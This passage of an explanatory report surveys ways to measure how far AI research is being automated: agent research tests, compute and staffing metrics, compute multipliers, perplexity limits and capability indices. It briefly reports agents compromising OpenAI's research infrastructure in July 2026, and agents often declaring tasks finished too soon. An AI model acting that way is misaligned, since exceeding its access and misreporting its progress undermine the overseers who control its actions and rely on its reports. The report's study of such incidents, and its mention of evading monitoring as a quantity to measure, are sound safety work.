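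Authors may favour their own approach, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Two of the project's leaders summarised the work in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology and acknowledged that they are known for being sceptical about recursive self-improvement. Their team included people with other views and published most of the material so that others can judge it. A poor scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and manage its work, could also have held the agent back. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show which parts of the research went wrong.

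Sending AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers avoids the authors' bias but creates other problems. In 2025, the developers of an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Developers can generate many papers cheaply and announce only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

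The Claude agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's supervision project had a single score to improve, which may explain why their success seems to conflict with these results. In METR's November tests, which had no such score, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

### Testing judgement one decision at a time

Whole projects take days and need expert graders, so Anthropic has tried testing research judgement on individual decisions. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases. Anthropic's models did better only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well.

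Nobody has measured what share of researchers' decisions resembles each group, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the overall comparison. If half of a researcher's decisions resembled one group and half the other, the model would win about 42% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the decisions resembled the detours.

This test is cheap enough to repeat with every model, and its questions come from real research. But a good researcher also notices when a series of reasonable steps is leading nowhere, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do this. A score for single decisions could therefore rise well before agents can complete a project, which would make it an early signal but possibly a false alarm.

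There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's own tasks, which include planning research projects. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these models' successors had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index but still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

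### Keeping a test useful from one model to the next

A test loses value once its answers are public. When METR started agents from an older speedrun record, it found that their training data had included later solutions. New unpublished questions avoid this problem, but their difficulty may vary from year to year. An assessor can correct for that by also giving the new questions to an old model. If the old model scores 20% on last year's set and 30% on this year's, the new set is probably easier, which would explain part of any newer model's gain.

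An agent might score low because it ran out of money, stopped early or had poor tools. An assessor who mistakes this for a lack of ability will give false reassurance. Publishing scores at several budgets, such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000, would show whether the agent was still improving when the test ended. METR tells its agents to continue until they reach a large spending limit, because they often declare the task finished too soon.

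Realistic tests can become too expensive to repeat. A single run of one test from OpenRSI, a research community that is building larger tests, takes 20,864 H100-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is about $42,000, and three attempts by each of ten models would cost over $1.2 million. An assessor could run cheap tests on every model and save the expensive ones for models that do unusually well. The cheap tests would still need to include some questions of judgement, because a model could become much better at choosing research directions without writing faster code.

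## Tracking spending, compute use and staff time

A company may be slow to use agents that do well in tests, but its accounts and personnel records show how far it has reorganised its research around AI. Lorica reports that METR reviewed staffing data and training compute in its autumn assessment of Anthropic.

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics that fall into four groups. Five are experimental, such as benchmark results, and two come from staff surveys. Three are operational, meaning the company collects them during research. The last four are organisational and cover staff, budgets and rules. Chan and colleagues rate how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the information is. The table gives their ratings for the six metrics that concern how work is organised.

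| Metric | What automation should do to it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of research spending | Raise it | High | Moderate |
| Division of compute between uses | Shift it towards internal AI agents | Moderate to high | High |
| Number of researchers | Lower it eventually | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Shift it towards directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
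| AI's part in major decisions | Increase it | Low to moderate | High |
| Actions agents may take without approval | Lengthen the list | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Benchmark results, by comparison, are highly feasible to collect and barely sensitive, which helps explain why they dominate public discussion.

### Compute as a share of research spending

Chan and colleagues call this metric the capital share, because computing equipment is capital in the economist's sense:

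capital share = compute costs of R&D / total R&D spending × 100%.

If AI agents take over work from people, an AI company spends more on the chips that run them and less on salaries than it otherwise would, so the share of its spending that goes to computing power rises. That share also rises if the company trains a bigger model, chips become more expensive, or staff waste computing power.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how AI could also have caused the rise in the capital share without replacing anyone. Researchers who work faster with AI have more ideas ready to test, which gives their company a reason to buy more compute for experiments.

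A hypothetical laboratory spends $300 million a year on research staff, $700 million on research compute, and nothing else, so its capital share is 70%. A year later the share is 85%. The table shows two ways this could have happened. In one, chip prices more than doubled. In the other, the laboratory spent an extra $1 billion on compute for agents instead of hiring.

| Invented figures | First year | Second year: dearer chips | Second year: agents instead of hiring |
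|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on staff | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Spending on research compute | $700 million | $1,700 million | $1,700 million |
| Capital share | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Price of a chip-hour | $2.00 | $4.86 | $2.00 |
| Chip-hours used | 350 million | 350 million | 850 million |
| Share of chip-hours used to run internal agents | 5% | 5% | 61% |

The accounts are identical in the two cases, but internal agents use 5% of chip-hours in one and 61% in the other. Knowing the price of chips would not be enough to work out the agents' share. If the laboratory had spent the extra $1 billion on a training run at the old price, the capital share would again be 85%, but the agents' share of chip-hours would have fallen to about 2%.

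Anthropic's spending in 2026 shows a price effect of this kind. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, which was more than in the whole first half of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half figure as $8.9 billion, based on the company's filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual.

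Public data give only rough limits for the capital share. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. If all of that $2.9 billion had gone to research, the capital share would have been about 59%. Some of it paid for sales and administration, so the true share was higher. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51% for the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 60% for its rival Z.ai in the first half of that year. Both companies published detailed accounts when they went public.

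The limits on the capital share are no tighter for 2026. R&D World puts Anthropic's total R&D spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of the year. If all of the $8.9 billion compute expense had gone to research, the capital share would have been 92%, but an unknown part of it went to serving customers. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how much of its compute expense went to research.

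### How a company divides its compute

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute they use for training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Inference means running a finished model, either internally, when the company's own agents do research, or externally, when customers use the product. As automation advances, internal inference should grow, especially relative to external inference, because if both grow by the same proportion, the company has probably just become bigger.

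Companies already track their compute closely to plan and control costs, so the main work is sorting it into categories. The choice of labels can change which use appears largest. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's final training runs, which produce the released models, and found that most of the company's compute in 2024 had gone to experiments. Training appears to dominate in the press reports Epoch AI cites, which put OpenAI's compute spending that year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a small share of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai.

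The choice of unit also affects comparisons between companies. Final training runs keep chips busy more consistently than experiments do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer arithmetic operations. If so, a company that reports FLOP will appear to experiment less than one that spends the same way but reports dollars.

An assessor needs the absolute amount of research compute as well as its percentage of the total, because growth in the number of customers can lower that percentage even while research compute increases greatly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. In the 2024 figures, R&D's share was about 69%. Over the same year, OpenAI's total computing capacity more than quadrupled. If the shares of spending roughly match the shares of chips, its research compute tripled.

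As hardware and software improve, agents also get more work out of the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a company that kept both its total compute and the share used by agents constant would still get nearly 1.8 times as much work from them a year later.

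Safety measures can also shift compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its new Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The division of compute changed sharply for reasons unrelated to how much research AI could do.

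### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

The same publication contains the most detailed public figures on internal agent use. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The investor Tom Tunguz puts the late-March figure at $14. The roughly 40-fold rise in under five months fits Epoch AI's estimate that spending has recently doubled about every month.

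The median understates total use because a minority of researchers use far more. At the 90th percentile, daily use exceeded $7,000. The mean must therefore have been at least $940, which is what it would be if the top tenth each used $7,000, the next 40% each used the median of $600, and the bottom half used nothing.

Such a steep rise is strong evidence that researchers changed how they work, but weaker evidence of how much more they achieved. A new model may cost more per task, and cheap access encourages people to let agents try things that probably won't work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending was flat into July and then rose sharply, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the jump reflects a better model, a more expensive one, or both. Counting tokens (the units of text a model processes) alongside dollars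 would help separate these effects.

Growth at this speed also has to end soon, because twelve more monthly doublings would take the median to about $2.5 million a day. A slowdown would therefore not be enough to show that automation has stalled.

OpenAI also measures how long agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Tunguz points out that one agent per person, running 24 hours a day, would already produce a ratio of 3. The ratio also includes idle and wasted hours.

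Company-wide adoption is a less useful indicator. The Next Web reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use its Codex agent, up from about 40% in August 2025. That share can hardly rise further, and it includes lawyers as well as researchers.

Spending on agents can also understate how much research is automated, because companies normally record the chips used in an experiment as experiment compute even when an agent launched it. In METR's speedrun tests, most of the money went on experiments even though agents did all the work. A company should record whether a person or an agent launched each experiment, as well as what kind of job it was.

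### Why the number of researchers can rise

If a few people with AI can do the work of many, a company needs fewer researchers. Companies can easily get headcount from personnel records, and outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn. But funding, the job market and changes of strategy also affect hiring, and automation can raise headcount before lowering it.

Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and completes two projects, each worth $600,000 to the company after paying for compute. The company gains $200,000 by hiring that person. If AI takes over half the work on each project, the researcher can complete four. If each is still worth $600,000, the gain from a new hire rises to $1.4 million, so the company has a reason to hire more people until compute or good ideas run short and further projects are worth less. These figures are invented, but Chan and colleagues expect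 the same pattern, in which human labour becomes more valuable as long as research still depends on tasks that only people can do, such as setting its direction. Once AI can do those tasks too, a new hire adds little and headcount may drop quickly, but only after most of the automation has already happened.

Rising headcount is therefore poor evidence against automation. Based on Epoch AI's staff figures, Anthropic's workforce is growing about threefold a year and OpenAI's about 1.7-fold. Compute spending is growing faster, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI. Compute spending per employee is therefore rising by about a third a year at Anthropic and about three quarters at OpenAI. Both numbers are crude, because the staff figures include salespeople and compute spending includes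 the cost of serving customers. Press reports and market research firms also differ by a factor of about two in their estimates of OpenAI's workforce.

Chan and colleagues suggest counting only researchers, and breaking the count down by team and seniority. This could reveal changes that the total hides, such as a company no longer hiring junior engineers but recruiting more senior scientists. They also suggest tracking how unequal researchers' performance is, since powerful tools may help skilled users much more than others. Salaries and compute budgets could serve as proxies for performance, though poor ones. Ways of working already vary widely within OpenAI, where the 90th-percentile researcher uses agents twelve times as much as the median researcher.

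### How researchers spend their time

Software could record researchers' screens and have an AI model sort the recordings by activity. Some activities are ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and attending meetings. Others exist only because of AI, such as instructing agents, reviewing their output and working out why they went wrong. A large shift in researchers' time from ordinary research to managing agents would be strong evidence of automation.

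For example, a researcher might go from 20 hours of coding a week to four, and spend ten hours directing and checking AI agents. AI has then freed six hours a week, but a company that looked only at coding time would count 16. A change of priorities could also move people from coding to planning without any help from AI. Screen-monitoring software doesn't record mental effort or ideas people have away from their desks. Employees may also reasonably object to having their screens watched. Reporting only averages for large groups would ease that concern, though the company would still be collecting the data.

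Time records would also show what share of their time researchers spend coding. When estimating uplift from the volume of code, Kwa had to guess what this share was before researchers had agents. A company that starts recording now can't recover the share for past years, but it can set a baseline for future ones.

Some evidence comes from records that companies keep anyway. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Better documentation or more reliable software could also have reduced requests for human help, but OpenAI's data show agents giving much more technical help over the same period.

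### AI's part in major decisions

The work left to humans increasingly consists of deciding what to do. Chan and colleagues propose a short survey each time a company makes a major decision, such as starting a large training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. Staff would report whether AI suggested the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they checked its work. Companies could add these questions to the forms managers already complete to approve such decisions.

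If AI moved from drafting memos to making recommendations that people adopt, that would suggest it is taking over research judgement, the part of research that has been hardest to automate. But managers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. They may also follow bad advice from AI, in which case its influence would rise without speeding up research.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also classified the text its coding agents produced and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction in both January and August 2026. But that fraction is a poor measure of influence, because a 300-word recommendation can determine months of work, while the code to carry it out may run to many thousands of lines. The proposed survey would measure influence directly.

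### What agents may do without approval

A permission list records which actions AI agents may take and how much human review each requires. These actions could include changing production code, opening sensitive data, launching training runs and deploying models. Companies already make these choices when they set up agents, so they mainly need to write them down in one place. As agents become more capable and reliable, companies will tend to let them do more alone. The rules can change before behaviour does, so the list may give an earlier signal than spending or headcount.

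Rules can differ from practice, for instance if a manager approves every request within seconds. A log of approvals would show how long reviewers took and how often they refused.

Permissions can also become stricter while automation advances. After the July incident, OpenAI imposed significant new restrictions when it restored the service its researchers used for training, but the median researcher's use of agents rose steeply over the same weeks. An assessor who saw only the permissions would have concluded that OpenAI was relying on agents less.

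## Measuring compute multipliers and effective compute

Compute multipliers measure how much more a company's researchers get out of the same computing power than they would have a year earlier. The company's accounts can show how much computing power went into a model, but not this gain in efficiency. Compute multipliers can rise before finished models improve, because developers try new training methods on small models first.

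### Reading a multiplier from two curves

Most measurements use loss, which falls as a model predicts text better. A researcher trains models of several sizes with the old method and plots their loss against training compute. The points usually lie close to a curve of the form

L = E + A × C^(−α).

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The researcher fits the constants A and α to the data, then repeats the runs with the new method on the same data, picks a loss value, and finds the compute at which each curve reaches it. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one 10²⁴, the multiplier is 3.

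The curves are nearly flat, so small errors in loss cause large errors in the multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports an α of 0.093 for a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. At that value, tripling the compute cuts the avoidable loss (L − E) by only about 10%, and a 1% error in the avoidable loss changes the multiplier by about 11%.

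A badly tuned baseline can cause a larger error. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. One small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that earlier researchers had recommended, and 5.9 without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On their LSTM curve, lowering the loss by that much takes about eight times as much compute, so keeping the recommended settings could have greatly exaggerated the transformer's advantage.

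Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing a new method report significantly larger gains than later papers that test it alongside other methods. Companies' figures for their own methods deserve similar caution.

### Combining multipliers

Suppose a developer adopts three methods with multipliers of 3, 1.5 and 1.2. If their benefits are independent, the combined multiplier is 5.4. A model trained using these methods with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP then has an effective compute of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount a developer using only the old methods would need to match it.

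In practice the benefits overlap. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four improvements. Measured one at a time, the improvements had multipliers whose product was 3.43, but the multiplier for all four together was only 1.33, or 2.7 if calculated from individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They suggest that an older component may work worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, as a Model T engine might in a modern car.

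A company should therefore test its complete new method against its complete old one. If the combined multiplier in the example were 4, effective compute would be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter less than the simple product gives.

### Estimates from published models

Outsiders cannot rerun a company's experiments, so many estimates rely on published results. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year.

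In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling formulas to data from hundreds of language models to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to yearly gains of 64-fold down to 1.5-fold. The 22,000-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues quote for 2012 to 2023 works out to about 2.5-fold a year.

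The companies that train the largest models also tend to use the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. Whitfill estimated in 2025 that correcting for this could make estimates of total algorithmic progress ten times smaller.

Developers rarely publish the loss of commercial models, so newer estimates start from capability indices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of Epoch AI's index, describes two direct checks. The first is to find the earliest model to reach a given capability, then look for later models that match it with less compute. The second is to track how much capability rises at a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI also estimates statistically how much of the overall gain came from larger training runs and how much from better software.

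A rough calculation shows how much this depends on compute data. Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.6 points a year at the frontier, a figure Ivanov cites in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, effective compute has grown about 13-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, so better methods would account for the remaining 2.5-fold. The report's own range for algorithmic efficiency, from a 2024 study, is 2-fold to 6-fold.

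Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model used. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people tend to guess too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. If an outsider assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that used 10²⁶, the estimated multiplier will be a third of its true value.

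### Why a multiplier can grow without new research

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs themselves to avoid guessing about compute. Most of the changes they tested made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) had a multiplier of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order had one of 1.44. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, had a multiplier of 7.9 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested improvements raised the total to 76, far below 22,000.

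Scale explains most of the difference. The α is 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a transformer, so the two curves move apart as compute grows. The transformer's compute multiplier is 7.9 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 29 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, growing about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Most of the estimated gain came from the switch to transformers, and another 3.7-fold came from a better balance between model size and training data. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, although the paper's abstract gives 6,930-fold. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% can lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. The annual rate varies less, from about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold.

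This is a problem for early warning, because a developer that discovers nothing can record a rising multiplier just by training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the assessor also states the baseline and the amount of compute.

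In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the distortion is small when companies measure often. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the multiplier appears to be about 3.3. The company then uses its 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the multiplier at fixed compute is 2.5.

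Davidson's numbers are made up, and he is guessing how companies calculate their figures. The transformer offers a rough check because its advantage grows strongly with scale. Tripling compute makes its compute multiplier about 1.5 times as large, which is noticeable but much smaller than the distortion that builds up over a decade.

If training runs started growing faster, an assessor could mistake the effect for faster research. For example, if a company went from tripling its training compute each year to increasing it tenfold, the multiplier for a method like the transformer would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year from scale alone, instead of 1.5. Companies should therefore publish the multiplier at both last year's compute and this year's. Testing only small models would not solve the problem, since some methods might help only at large scale.

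### The speedrun as a measure at fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem because the model stays about the same size and the data do not change. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the speedrun to estimate that training became 1.61 times as efficient each year between 2019 and 2026. Almost all the time saved during the speedrun came from using fewer FLOP, and other software improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

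The estimated yearly speed-up depends heavily on the dates chosen. Contestants achieved their 31-fold speed-up in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach treats the starting program as equivalent to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and spreads a gain of about 30-fold over seven years. This seems fairer, because contestants used many ideas developed before the contest began.

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
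|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, published language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.8 (1.5–64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 (1.8–2.6) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at about 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach, speedrun with fixed data | 2019–2026 | About 30 | 1.6 |

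The close match between the last two rows is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold total gain and the speedrun implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some of the contestants' tricks work only in this contest or on small models, and that the experiments did not cover some innovations.

### What the multiplier leaves out

Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data, because a model gets a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten benchmarks instead. They trained models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, so an assessor who held the data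 fixed would have missed the larger gain.

It is uncertain how well this applies to frontier models. Careful filtering helps small models most, while large ones have the capacity to learn from almost any data. Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain comes from using data better, for example by not training on the same text many times. He guesses better data quality alone gave only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain. Including data raises his speedrun estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

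After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Models can also use more compute while answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The switch also increased the compute needed for each answer, so a company that counted only training compute would overstate how much compute the switch saved.

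The multiplier does not exist if the old method stops improving below the new method's performance, because no amount of compute will close the gap. Other innovations make larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. Patel and Han consider this the main contribution of better model designs. A small-scale test might show a multiplier close to 1 for such an innovation, even if no frontier model could be trained without it.

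### Perplexity as a yardstick

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's pretraining results on 22 November 2026, giving outsiders a rare look at a company's own measurements. It proposed that developers use perplexity to compare progress and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a small piece of text). A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

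Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

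*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Multipliers did not necessarily grow seven times as fast, because converting loss into compute requires the old method's curve of loss against compute. But if effective compute had grown at a steady rate, that curve predicts that loss would have fallen more and more slowly, so the acceleration needs an explanation.

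Faster research is only one possibility. The LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) points to reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company may then have fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This would fit with loss having hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

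There may also be a measurement problem, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens and the test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another concern is that newer models train on more code, which could help them on a test made of code. Ivanov found that this mattered little for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Code, web text and a mixture of other texts all gave similar results.

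Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss. Readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels, because each company tests on its own code.

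Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's capability index, as reported in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale as Epoch AI's, the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to about an 11-fold increase in effective compute, close to Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate for reasoning models. On the same assumption, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to about a 30-fold increase.

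Ivanov measured the same effect over time in 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit led companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

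Kaplan expects a limit to have this effect, and warns that scaling up reinforcement learning may be more dangerous than scaling up pretraining. He also objects that companies could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test a model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

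Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity could still be one of them, and developers could make it easier to compare. Ivanov tested every model on text written after its training data ended and adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same with a shared set of new documents, chosen by an outside evaluator after training has finished.

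## Detecting a change in the speed of capability gains

Assessors have to test finished models to find out whether capabilities are improving faster, because loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A capability index suits this better than any single benchmark, because its harder tests can still measure progress after models score near the maximum on the easier ones.

### One scale for old and new models

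The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from a circular definition, which Epoch AI sets out in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A model is capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is difficult if capable models score badly on it. A program estimates both at once, by searching for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In a common form of that theory, the expected score is

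1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

For example, suppose a is 0.1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 140. An early model scores 27% on it, so its ability is 130. A second model scores 73%, so its ability is 150. The second model also scores 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 160. A third model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 170. The third model is 40 points above the first, although they never took the same test. This comparison depends entirely on the second model, and if its result on the new benchmark was a fluke, the third model's estimated ability is wrong too.

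The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the number of points gained per year therefore means nothing by itself, but a change in that rate indicates faster or slower progress. This assumes that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The assumption follows from the formula and is hard to check independently.

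### Anthropic's version of the index

In April 2026 Anthropic began publishing its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are only loosely linked, and an AECI of 161 is not equivalent to an ECI of 161.

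AECI scores published on different dates are not quite comparable either. Anthropic recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which slightly changes the old scores. The early scale may also have contained a mistake. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd says he was told that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which made its numbers too high. By July the anchor was the original version, from June 2024. Shifting or stretching the scale affects every model in the same way, so it would not change the ratio between two slopes.

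### Comparing two slopes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposed using such an index to detect a sudden acceleration, and Anthropic adapted the test. An assessor first picks a breakpoint, the date when the pace may have changed, and a baseline period before it. The assessor then keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones and fits one straight line to those before the breakpoint and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If the best models gained 14 points a year before the breakpoint and 28 after it, the ratio is 2.

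The choice of baseline can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose models gained 8 points a year until early 2024 and 16 points a year ever since. An assessor looking for a change in 2026 who uses a baseline with equal periods before and after early 2024 gets a baseline slope of about 12 points a year. The 2026 slope is then about 1.3 times the baseline, although the rate of progress didn't change in 2026.

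### The acceleration that came with reasoning models

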